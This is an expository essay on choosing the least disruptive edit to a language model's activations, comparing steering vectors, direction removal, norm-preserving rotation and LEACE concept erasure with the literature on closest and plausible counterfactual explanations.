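# Defining the least disruptive edit to a language model's activations

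## Editing a model's activations and the cost of the edit

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The trained weights stay the same, and whoever runs the model can turn the edit on or off for each request. Researchers have used activation steering to make models more truthful, less prone to flattery or more likely to refuse dangerous requests. However, an edit aimed at one behaviour usually disturbs others. The obvious remedy is to make the smallest edit that produces the intended behaviour, but there are several reasonable ways to measure an edit's size, and they lead to different edits.

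### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers transforms the list, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is this list at one layer and one token position. It is a vector, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Small models have hundreds of these dimensions, and large ones have tens of thousands.

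*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model of a transformer that much steering work relies on. Each layer takes a token's current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever an editor adds at layer six is therefore still in the sum at layer twenty, unless a layer in between cancels it.

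Different pieces of information also have to share directions in the stream. Halfway up a fifty-layer model, Elhage and colleagues count about a hundred times as many neurons (the small computing units inside a layer) in the layers below as there are dimensions in the stream. A push along one direction is therefore likely to change several pieces of information at once.

### Adding a vector, removing a direction

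Most steering starts from a contrast. An experimenter collects prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that do not, runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, write it as

s = E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

where h is the activation and C is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. Steering then replaces h with h + αs. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Recipes vary in the details: the survey of methods in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) runs from a single pair of prompts, with the vector added at one token position, to averages over many pairs, with the vector added at every position. In all of them the push is the same whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues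 (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that it amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output every time.

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that if the two sets of prompts also differ in length, syntax or answer format, the difference of averages picks up those differences too. There is still a good theoretical reason to use it, set out in *diff in means*, a post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. Suppose the model encodes the behaviour along a direction that nobody knows exactly, because the labels are noisy or the model's concept differs a little from ours. Every linear predictor that does better than a constant guess must then have a positive inner product with the difference of averages. Adding that difference moves the output of every such predictor the right way, and its worst-case effect across them is the best of any edit of the same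 length. An editor who knows the predictor's direction can do better by moving straight along it.

The other common edit removes a direction. With v a vector of length one, it replaces h with

h − (h·v)v

which deletes the component of h along v and keeps everything at right angles to it. Here the size of the push depends on the input: an activation with nothing along v does not move. Later layers can write the component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one direction at all 80 layers of a model. Most of the behaviour under study disappeared, but 9 completions in one half of the experiment and 5 in the other still showed it.

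The change δ is the edited activation minus the original. Addition gives δ = αs and removal gives δ = −(h·v)v. In both cases, the experimenter derives the direction of δ from the behaviour, without checking what else that direction represents.

### A safety edit that spoiled arithmetic

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, from complying with dangerous requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 24,576 features and used 32 at a time. They gave the model a single prompt requesting a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, noted which features were active while it refused, and tested whether turning those features up made it refuse other prompts.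 Feature 22373 worked best.

Their edit holds this feature at a constant high value after the sixth layer, whatever the prompt. The stronger of their two settings holds it at 12, so the edit is δ = (12 − c)f, where c is the feature's natural value and f is its direction. This edit again moves the activations along a single direction.

The edit raised the share of unsafe prompts refused from 58% to 96% on Wild Guard, a test set that includes disguised dangerous requests. But it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 69% to 36%, where blind guessing would score 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 36%.

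O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers and found none; the model was giving wrong answers. One problem asked how many flats were empty in a building with 15 floors, 8 flats per floor and three-quarters of the flats occupied. The correct answer is 30, but the model gave 270. On the multiple-choice exam, it chose C more often, although each letter is correct about equally often.

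The loss of accuracy does not seem to be specific to refusal. Turning up a feature for philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Setting the refusal feature to 10 instead of 12 still made the model refuse 91% of the unsafe prompts, and kept its scores at 59% on MMLU and 70% on GSM8K. This is a better tradeoff, but still a poor one for anyone who needs correct arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues say the damage surprised them, and they do not propose a mechanism for it.

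The problem persists in later models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and found that no form of activation steering had a stronger effect than a written prompt without also having larger side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour shifted, on average, roughly 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The count varied widely between behaviours. In the smallest model, steering initiative shifted 36 others, while steering the detection of harmful intent shifted only 9. The typical shift was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas random directions moved the scores by less than 0.01 points. This suggests that side effects depend heavily on the direction of an edit, and that reducing its strength solves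 only part of the problem.

### Three choices inside "the smallest edit"

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as constrained minimisation. It defines collateral damage as the average squared change an edit causes along feature directions other than the target. More generally, the task is to find the edit δ with the lowest cost among all those that achieve the required effect and lead to a permitted result. The search for a counterfactual explanation, the nearest altered input that would have changed a classifier's decision, has the same form.

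The cost of an edit measures how much it disturbs the model. The usual measure is the edit's length, often chosen by default. EleutherAI, for instance, compares edits of equal length in its argument for the difference of averages, and so assumes that an edit of a given length does equal harm in every direction. The cost could instead weight directions by how much natural activations vary along them, measure how far the edited activations are from those the model normally produces, or measure how much the model's output changes.

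The success condition specifies what the edit must achieve. The easiest kind to write down uses a probe, a simple classifier that measures the behaviour as a weighted sum qᵀh of the activation h. The vector q is the probe's direction, and the condition qᵀδ = ρ requires the edit δ to change the sum by exactly ρ. Gaintseva and colleagues impose a condition on a whole population of activations, which must have zero covariance with the concept label after the edit, so that a linear predictor cannot use them to predict the label.

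Neither condition refers to the model's behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) stresses the difference between information a model represents and information it uses to produce its output. A probe can recover a property from an activation even if no later computation depends on that property. In that case, an edit can lower the probe's score to any level without changing the behaviour. Safety depends on behaviour, and the probe score serves as a proxy because it is easy to measure and simplifies the mathematics. A result about the smallest change in the score therefore applies to behaviour only to the extent that the score tracks it.

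The last choice is which results to permit. Nguyen and colleagues require the edited activation to keep its original length, so the edit can only change its direction. Gaintseva and colleagues allow any affine map (multiplication by a fixed matrix, then addition of a fixed vector), but the same map must apply to every activation. A steering vector is more restricted still, since it adds the same vector to every activation. Another option is to permit only edited activations that resemble natural ones. The cost could instead penalize unnatural results, but this may select a different edit than banning them would.

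Nguyen and colleagues find the least damaging rotation of a single activation. Gaintseva and colleagues find the affine map that moves a population of activations least, on average, while meeting a condition on covariance. Both edits are minimal, but asking which is smaller makes little sense without first specifying the cost, the condition and the set of permitted edits.

### The cheapest edit under a quadratic cost

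One version of the problem has an exact solution, and it covers several of the proposals. Let any δ be permitted, let the success condition be qᵀδ = ρ, and let the cost be

δᵀMδ

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero edit a positive cost. If M is diagonal, the cost is M₁₁δ₁² + M₂₂δ₂² and so on, and each diagonal entry is the price of squared movement along one axis. Off-diagonal entries add a charge, or a discount, for moving along two axes together.

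The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the condition. At the cheapest edit, no small step that respects the condition can lower the cost any further, which means that the gradient of the cost must be a multiple of the gradient of the condition. Write that multiple as λ and form

L = ½δᵀMδ − λ(qᵀδ − ρ)

in which the ½ only tidies the derivative. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Mδ = λq, hence δ = λM⁻¹q. Substituting this into the condition gives λqᵀM⁻¹q = ρ, which fixes λ. The solution is

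δ = ρM⁻¹q / (qᵀM⁻¹q)

and its cost is ρ² / (qᵀM⁻¹q).

The edit δ has the lowest cost of any edit that meets the condition. Any other such edit has the form δ + k with qᵀk = 0, and its cost is that of δ, plus kᵀMk, plus a cross term 2kᵀMδ. Because Mδ = λq, the cross term equals 2λkᵀq, which is zero. The other edit therefore costs kᵀMk more than δ.

The denominator qᵀM⁻¹q and the scalar ρ set the edit's size and sign, while M⁻¹q sets the line it lies along. Since the behaviour has already fixed q, M determines that line. With a diagonal M, each coordinate of δ is proportional to qᵢ/Mᵢᵢ, so the edit is largest in coordinates where a unit change affects the reading a lot and adds little to the cost. Doubling every entry of M doubles the cost but leaves the edit unchanged, so only the relative sizes of M's entries affect the edit.

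If M is the identity matrix, edits of equal length are equally disruptive in every direction, and the least disruptive edit is δ = ρq/(qᵀq), a step straight along q. *Where Paths Split* (2026) derives this case in full. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses a variant that only requires the reading to reach a threshold. There, ρ is the shortfall, and an activation already past the threshold is not edited. For any other M, the direction of the reading and the direction of the least disruptive edit generally differ. An experimenter who trains a probe and subtracts a multiple of its weight vector has in effect set M to the identity, perhaps without realizing it.

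Some matrices assign zero penalty to movement in certain directions, so M⁻¹ does not exist. *FishBack* (2026) encounters this problem with a matrix that measures an edit by its effect on the model's output. It uses a pseudo-inverse instead, which discards movement along the unpenalized directions, and in practice it adds a small multiple of the identity so that every direction has some penalty. This caution is sensible because the penalty is zero only in the quadratic approximation, and a longer step in the same direction could still do harm. If q had a component along an unpenalized direction, the unmodified problem would be degenerate, because an edit could change the reading by any amount with no penalty.

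### A running example

Two dimensions are enough to make the different costs disagree. Suppose the activations h = (h₁, h₂) have mean zero and second-moment matrix

Σ = diag(9, 1)

The second-moment matrix is the average of hhᵀ over a body of reference text, and with mean zero it equals the covariance. The first coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. A probe reads some unsafe behaviour along q = (1, 1), so its score is h₁ + h₂. The edit has to lower that score by 2. Hence ρ = −2, and the success condition is

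δ₁ + δ₂ = −2

Every edit on this line reduces the probe's output by the same amount. The reduction can come entirely from the first coordinate, with δ = (−2, 0), entirely from the second, with δ = (0, −2), or from any combination of the two. However, a shift of 2 is two-thirds of a standard deviation for the first coordinate and two standard deviations for the second. Editing the first coordinate might therefore be less disruptive, since activations already vary that much along it. Or it might be more disruptive, if the coordinate varies so widely because it carries much of the information that later layers use.

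## The closest or the most plausible alternative in counterfactual explanations

Researchers who explain automated decisions were arguing about what counts as the smallest change well before activation steering became common. When a bank's model refuses someone a loan and she asks why, one possible answer is that her income was £30,000 and she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, call an answer that describes what would have had to be different a counterfactual explanation. The applicant can use it without understanding the model, either by checking whether the bank had her income right or by trying to earn more.

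A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan describes a change to the applicant's details that would have secured the loan. Many changes would have done so, including an income of £10 million, so the explanation needs a rule for choosing among them. Wachter and colleagues choose the alternative that changes the applicant's details least. Critics object that the result may describe an applicant who could not exist, and they look for the nearest plausible applicant instead.

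### The nearest input with a different outcome

The rule of least change draws on the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. Wachter and colleagues keep the idea of a closest possible world, but they start with the outcome C, the loan, and look for the closest A that brings it about. They decline to say which measure of distance between worlds is right. They also use no causal model, so their search can raise an applicant's income while her job and savings stay the same.

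In the computational version, x is the list of the applicant's details, f(x) is the model's score, y′ is the score she needs and d is a measure of distance. The explanation is the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises moving away from x. The weight λ rises until the score is close enough to y′. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, write the same idea as a constrained problem:

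minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5

where a score of 0.5 or more means approval. In the terms used for edits, the distance is the cost, the new decision is the success condition, and any x′ at all is permitted.

The choice of d can change which alternative is closest. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance-exam score and earlier grade average, then asked what would have given each student an exactly average prediction. One student had an exam score of 36, a grade average of 3.9 and a prediction somewhat above average. Under Euclidean distance, the closest alternative had a higher exam score, 39.2, and a much lower grade average, 2.6. Grade averages span a narrower range than exam scores, so even a large drop in grade average added little distance. When Wachter and colleagues divided each variable by its standard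 deviation, the closest alternative became an exam score of 32.4 and a grade average of 3.8. In the notation used for activations, this rescaling replaces the identity matrix with a diagonal M whose entries are one over each variable's variance.

### Absurd suggestions and adversarial examples

The first of those two explanations also used an impossible value for race. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the closest alternative for this student had a value of 2.02, and the one for another student had −0.65. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bank telling a customer that he needs to earn a negative amount of money.

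Limiting the values each variable can take rules out the most obviously implausible counterfactuals. When Wachter and colleagues forced race to be either 0 or 1, the search stopped changing it. But these limits don't rule out impossible combinations of ordinary values, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years of work experience.

The more serious difficulty is adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. An attacker can change an image so little that people see no difference, and the classifier will still assign it to a different class. Wachter and colleagues raise this problem, the main objection to their formulation, in the paper that introduced it. They point out that the smallest such change is a counterfactual. They suspect that the altered images lie just outside the space of real images, and conclude that it is at least as important for a solution to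 come from a *possible* world as to be close.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far the resemblance goes. Suppose that near x the score is linear, f(x) = wᵀx + b, and has to rise by m. The shortest change that does this is

x′ − x = m w / (wᵀw)

DeepFool, an attack on classifiers, repeatedly takes the step −f(x)w/(wᵀw), which brings a linear score to the boundary at zero. If the applicant also needs a score of zero, then m = −f(x) and this step is identical to the counterfactual change. Carlini and Wagner's attack moves along w by an amount that depends on a setting, and it reaches the same point for one value of that setting. If we rename w to q and m to ρ, the same formula gives the least disruptive edit to an activation when M is the identity.

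Requiring realism also fails to separate explanations from attacks. One explanation method and one attack method both search the internal space of a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, for the nearest point that changes the decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two objectives are the same if both methods use the same generative model and hold no features fixed. In their experiments, these two methods also gave more similar results than the other pairs did. An explanation therefore differs from an attack in the purpose of the change and in whether a person would agree that the input now belongs to the other class, neither of which is part of the objective.

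### Closest points after a small change to the model

An applicant needs time to follow a counterfactual explanation, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024) defines robustness to model change as the requirement that a sufficiently small change to the model does not change the decision on x′. The closest points are unlikely to meet this requirement because the search stops as soon as the decision changes. This leaves x′ at the boundary, and a slight shift of the boundary can put it back on the wrong side.

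In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) retrained credit models after removing a single data point from the training set. The retrained models accepted only about 73% of the explanations that two closest-point methods had produced for the original model. They accepted 92.5% when the explanation was instead the nearest real data point that the original model approved.

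Hamman and colleagues suggest a further reason for the difference. Two networks trained on nearly the same data must give roughly the same outputs where there is data, but they can differ elsewhere. Their theory therefore assumes that a point's score varies little across retrained models if the point lies on the data manifold, the region that real data occupy. A closest point outside that region would then be at risk both because the boundary is nearby and because its score could change unpredictably with retraining.

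Real data points can lie close to the boundary too, so Dutta and colleagues test for stability directly. They average the model's scores at random points around a candidate x′ and subtract the standard deviation of those scores. Their method, RobX, moves the candidate towards a stable real data point until this difference exceeds a threshold.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran the broadest of these comparisons. They took small neural networks trained on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each, for example by retraining on resampled data, starting from new random weights or changing the architecture. The table shows four of the methods on two of the datasets, home-equity credit applications and breast-cancer diagnoses. "Still valid" is the average share of explanations that kept their intended outcome across the altered networks. The distance is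 the average absolute change per variable, after dividing each change by the variable's typical spread.

| Method | Credit: still valid | Credit: distance | Cancer: still valid | Cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest real data point | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| RobX, milder setting | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |

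Nearly half of the explanations from Wachter and colleagues' search failed on the credit data. RobX avoided almost all failures, but its explanations were about twice as far away. Robustness may not require distance or realism, however. APΔS accepts a point only if the decision survives more than a thousand small random changes to the network's weights, and it has no requirement that the point be near real data. On the credit data, its explanations were the closest of all and failed less often than real data points did, but on the cancer data 41% of them failed. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that small random changes to the weights alter about 1% of a network's predictions, while retraining on resampled data alters about 5%. A method that protects against small random changes may therefore not protect against retraining.

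Some failures of this kind are acceptable. Dutta and colleagues note that if the economy changes and lending rules change with it, the explanation should change too.

### Adding plausibility to the search

The simplest remedy only permits points that have actually occurred. With D the set of real data points, the problem becomes

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.5 and x′ ∈ D

The counterfactual is a real person whom the model approved, so it cannot be absurd. But in a small dataset, the nearest such person may have little in common with the applicant.

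Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, permit new points as long as they lie where data are dense. Their condition is

p(x′) ≥ τ

where p is the estimated density of the desired class and τ is a threshold. They approximate p by a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with a centre μ and a covariance matrix S. For a single cluster, the condition turns into

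(x′ − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x′ − μ) ≤ a constant

The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre. This distance divides by natural variance, so a point may lie farther from the centre in directions where the cluster is wide. Here it measures plausibility, by how unusual the destination is. Artelt and Hammer also list the Mahalanobis distance between x and x′ as a possible choice of d, where it would measure closeness, by the length of the move.

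In their experiments, the threshold was the median density of the training points in the desired class. This is strict, since half of the real members of that class would fail it. The explanations became more typical, but they were also much further from the original. On a dataset of wines, the median distance rose from 5.2 to 49.6 with one type of classifier and from 3.9 to 66.9 with another. On a dataset of house prices, it nearly doubled with the first classifier, while density barely increased.

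In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) link counterfactuals to the data differently. They call a counterfactual x′ justified if a continuous path connects it to a training point that the model classifies correctly, and the model assigns every point on the path to the same class as x′. This rules out counterfactuals in isolated regions that a model can assign to a class without having seen any examples of that class there. In practice, it is impossible to check every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues use a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next.

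To see how common the pockets are, they took test instances from several small datasets and sampled points around each, as far out as the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, 29% to 81% of the instances had at least one unjustified counterfactual in this neighbourhood, and the average share of counterfactuals that were unjustified ranged from 0.05% to 27%. They then ran three existing explanation methods on instances where more than 25% of the counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the resulting explanations were justified, so the methods usually avoided the pockets, but not reliably.

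A justified point can still be far from any real example, because the path may be long. The workshop paper by Laugel and colleagues therefore adds a ratio. It takes a, the nearest correctly classified training point of the same class as x′, and divides the distance from x′ to a by the distance from a to its own nearest neighbour in that class. In one illustration, two methods' explanations of the same prediction scored 0.82 and 12.98, and the second explanation was far outside the data. Laugel and colleagues also report that, in experiments still under way, adversarial examples seemed to pass the justification test.

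### What closeness preserves

Closest counterfactuals have the advantage of describing the model, which plausible ones can fail to do. Artelt and Hammer prove that if a classifier never makes a mistake on the data, the nearest plausible counterfactual depends only on the data. Every point where the desired class has positive density is already on the right side of the boundary, so the condition f(x′) ≥ 0.5 is redundant. Two perfect classifiers would therefore have the same explanations even if they behaved quite differently away from the data.

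Artelt and Hammer welcome this because it simplifies the computation. They saw something close to it in practice with images of handwritten digits, where two different types of classifier had visibly different closest counterfactuals but almost identical plausible ones. This may be fine for an applicant who wants advice, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to find out what a particular model does, including whether it has learned something it should not have.

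Experimental evidence also suggests that closeness helps people learn. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, expected the opposite. They built an online game in which players fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank according to a hidden rule. Growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only when combined with certain amounts of plant 4 or plant 5. After every second round, the game showed the player which choices would have led to a better result. One group saw the closest such choices, while the other saw the closest ones in the model's training data, which is how the study defined plausible.

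Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed 74, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group, after excluding those who failed checks on attention and effort. The closest group ended the game with larger packs. Their advantage developed during the game, as the interaction between group and round was significant (p = 0.017) but the overall difference between the groups was not (p = 0.112). The effect was small, and the researchers had excluded 16 people from the plausible group but 10 from the closest group.

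The closest group played better but was no better at identifying which plants mattered. When asked afterwards, the plausible group judged 3.2 of the five plants correctly on average, reliably better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The closest group averaged 2.9, which was not reliably better than guessing. The difference between the groups was not significant, and they rated the explanations as equally helpful. The study therefore offers more evidence that the closest counterfactuals help people choose their next move than that they help people understand the game.

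Kuhl and colleagues think the abstract setting may explain the result. The players had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so a typical meal looked no more sensible to them than an untypical one. But they could easily compare a small correction with their own last choice.

People behave differently when they know the subject. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) compares people's edits with the output of four counterfactual methods. In the study, 42 computer science students were given 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabelled, and were asked to edit each image to help the program label it correctly. They changed the images more than three of the methods did, and the results looked like good examples of the correct digit. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes possible, and their edits were smaller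 than the other students' but still larger than the machine's.

A pilot with five people and 30 doodles of everyday objects gave the same result. When the classifier mistook a helicopter for a mushroom, people added rotor blades, whereas the methods changed a few pixels with no visible effect.

The task probably encouraged large edits. The students could not see where the classifier's boundary lay, so they had good reason to draw an obvious 5 if they wanted to make sure the program recognised it. The study shows what people produce but did not test whether anyone learns more from such images. Its results are therefore compatible with those of the alien game, where the players did not know what a typical case looked like.

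Delaney and colleagues also scored every image on several standard measures of plausibility, which gave conflicting results. For digits, Revise, a method that relies on a generative model, scored by far the best on a measure based on the density of neighbouring images, but by far the worst on a measure of how confidently the classifier recognised the intended digit. The human edits scored best on the latter measure. A claim that one method's results are more plausible than another's therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

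### Sparsity as a third aim

People find an explanation easier to follow if it mentions only one or two things, so many methods also try to change as few variables as possible. This aim can conflict with closeness. Suppose an applicant is two points short, and the score rises by two points for every extra £10,000 of income and one point for every extra £10,000 of savings. The shortest change in Euclidean distance adds £8,000 of income and £4,000 of savings, a length of about £8,900. The sparsest change adds only £10,000 of income, which is longer but simpler advice.

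Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute changes, so the sparse answer is closer here, with a total of £10,000 against £12,000. Wachter and colleagues used this distance to explain predictions of diabetes risk, and their explanations often changed only one measurement, such as the patient's insulin level.

Sparsity can also conflict with plausibility, because real variables move together. Changing one and holding the rest fixed may produce a combination that never occurs, while a real person who got the loan will usually differ from the applicant in many ways. Delaney and colleagues make a related point about Revise, which may not give sparse results because it makes its changes in the generative model's internal space, where one step can affect many pixels.

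How sparse a change is also depends on the units used to count it. Drawing rotor blades on a helicopter adds one part but alters many pixels. The students' edits were sparse in meaningful parts but not in pixels, which may be why they look both simple and natural.

### From a person to a network

The mathematics of the closest counterfactual applies unchanged to activations, and so does the warning about adversarial examples. An edit straight along a probe's direction is also the smallest adversarial perturbation of that probe. A changed reading is therefore weak evidence of changed behaviour, because the probe's reading does not determine what the model does. This problem matters less for the loan applicant, because the bank acts on the classifier's decision and will lend her the money if she crosses the boundary, however odd her details are.

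The problem of retraining has a counterpart in activation editing. The language model normally isn't retrained between choosing an edit and applying it, but a probe trained on a slightly different set of prompts would have a slightly different q. An edit that barely meets its target on one probe could therefore miss it on the other. This is a reason to leave a safety margin, even though it makes the edit larger.

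Plausibility means something different for activations than for loan applications. A loan applicant has to be able to reach the suggested state, by earning more or borrowing less. An experimenter writes the edited activation straight into the model, so its plausibility depends on how the later layers respond to it, not on whether a prompt could have produced it. Those layers learned from natural activations, and Hamman and colleagues' assumption about retrained models suggests why an unnatural one might be a problem, since training data constrain a network's output only near the data. This is the main argument for on-manifold edits, which keep activations within the range that natural ones occupy. We cannot tell from the literature on counterfactual explanations whether the argument is right, because in a loan decision nothing further is computed from x′.

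Plausibility tests are also harder to apply to activations. Laugel and colleagues designed theirs for tables with few variables. They left high-dimensional data, which would include activations, for later work, as did Artelt and Hammer, who use density estimates. Restricting the search to real data points avoids estimating a density, but it would mean replacing the activation with one recorded on another prompt, which would also bring in whatever else that prompt was about.

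The user studies are the least informative about activations, because a network does not learn from an edit or compare it with the previous state. Sparsity is usually preferred because a person has to read the list of changes, which does not apply to a network. A sparse edit can also still be disruptive. In the refusal experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, changing a single feature spoiled the model's arithmetic.

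## The smallest change by length, for one activation and for a population

If an edit does equal harm in every direction, the least disruptive edit is the shortest one. In the running example, the probe reads h₁ + h₂ and the edit has to lower that reading by 2. With M set to the identity, the general solution gives

δ = ρq/(qᵀq) = −2 × (1, 1)/2 = (−1, −1)

This edit has length √2, about 1.41, whereas an edit that takes the whole reduction from one coordinate has length 2. The reduction splits equally because both coordinates have the same weight in the reading. The first coordinate moves by a third of its standard deviation and the second by a full standard deviation, but both moves add equally to the length.

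Removing a direction solves the same problem with a different ρ. Let v be a vector of length one, so that the reading is h·v. Bringing the reading to zero requires ρ = −h·v, and the shortest edit that does this is δ = −(h·v)v, which is direction removal.

Zero is not always a sensible target. In the running example, removing the probe's direction moves the activation (3, 1), which has a reading of 4, to (1, −1). The same edit moves (−3, 1), which has a reading of −2, to (−2, 2), raising its reading to 0. If a high reading indicates unsafe behaviour, this second edit moves an activation on the safe side towards the unsafe side. Editing only activations whose reading is above a threshold can avoid this.

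### Holding the activation's length fixed

The shortest edit usually changes the activation's length. For example, adding (−1, −1) to (3, 1) gives (2, 0), which shortens the activation from 3.16 to 2. Nguyen and colleagues rule out changes in length because the size of an added steering vector can alter the distribution of activations inside the model and degrade its performance. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the lengths of last-token activations in four models and found standard deviations of only 2.5% to 7.3% of the mean. They therefore treat the activations at a layer as points on a sphere and restore the original length after every edit.

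The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle. Spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, moves the activation along this arc towards the steering direction until the angle between them is small enough. Let s be the steering direction, scaled to length one, and let r be the length of h. Any activation can then be written as

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) u)

where c is the cosine of its angle with s, and u is a direction of length one at right angles to s. To reach a target cosine γ, Slerp replaces h with

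r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) u)

No other activation with this length and cosine is closer to h. The distance between two vectors of equal length shrinks as their inner product grows, and replacing u with any other direction at right angles to s would make the inner product smaller. Slerp's plane of rotation depends on the activation, whereas Angular Steering, a related method that *Selective Steering* (2026) describes and builds on, rotates every activation within the same fixed plane.

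Requiring the activation to keep its length can change the edit considerably. If the activation (3, 1) must keep its length while its reading falls from 4 to 2, it can move only to (3, −1) or (−1, 3). The nearer point is (3, −1), so the edit is (0, −2). The whole reduction now comes from the coordinate that naturally varies least.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the case for fixed lengths on seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They first checked whether length carries information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity, and found that the information is in the direction. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length one scored within a percentage point of probes trained on the originals. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, while guessing would score about 50%.

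Activation lengths vary more than the spherical picture suggests. At the last prompt token, their standard deviation was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Steering edits the generated tokens, where the standard deviation was 11% to 21% of the mean in the six instruction-tuned models and 90% in the one base model.

Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated activations to a set cosine γ and multiplied their length by a factor β. They measured harm by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. At γ = 0.7, perplexity rose to 263 times its normal value with β = 0.9, 152 times with the length unchanged, and 84 times with β = 1.2. The effect on the target behaviour varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across these settings. All three would make a model unusable in practice, and there is little reason to steer so hard. Rotation alone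 to γ = 0.3 improved the target measures by 6.0 points and raised perplexity 1.7-fold, while rotation to γ = 0.5 improved them by 6.7 points and raised perplexity eightfold.

These results cast doubt on length as a measure of disruption, because the longest edit did the least harm. For an activation that starts at right angles to s, the edit to γ = 0.7 has length 0.72r with β = 0.9, 0.76r with β = 1 and 0.85r with β = 1.2. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation at fixed length leaves less room for everything else the activation represents. The formula is consistent with this, since rotating such an activation to γ = 0.7 shrinks its component at right angles to s to 71% of its original size. Adding a multiple of s leaves that component unchanged, and when they chose the multiple separately for each token to reach the same cosine, strong steering by addition did much less damage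 than rotation.

In another test, they held the length and the cosine fixed and turned u by 0.2 radians. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they turned it towards a random direction, but by 32% to 43% when they turned it towards a direction along which activations vary a lot. They had only two cases of each kind, but the difference suggests that movements of the same length can do different amounts of harm depending on their direction.

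### Erasing a concept from a population

So far each activation has had its own edit and its own target. An editor can instead choose one rule for all activations and require something of the population as a whole. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, look for the rule that hides a concept from every linear classifier while changing the activations as little as possible on average. With C = 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, their problem is

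minimise E‖Ah + b − h‖² subject to Cov(Ah + b, C) = 0

where the matrix A and the vector b define the rule. They call the solution least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE.

Zero covariance means that activations with and without the concept have the same average, so any linear predictor has the same average output for both groups. The usual ways of scoring predictions use a convex loss, and under such a loss, replacing varied outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as any linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess, the averages must be equal.

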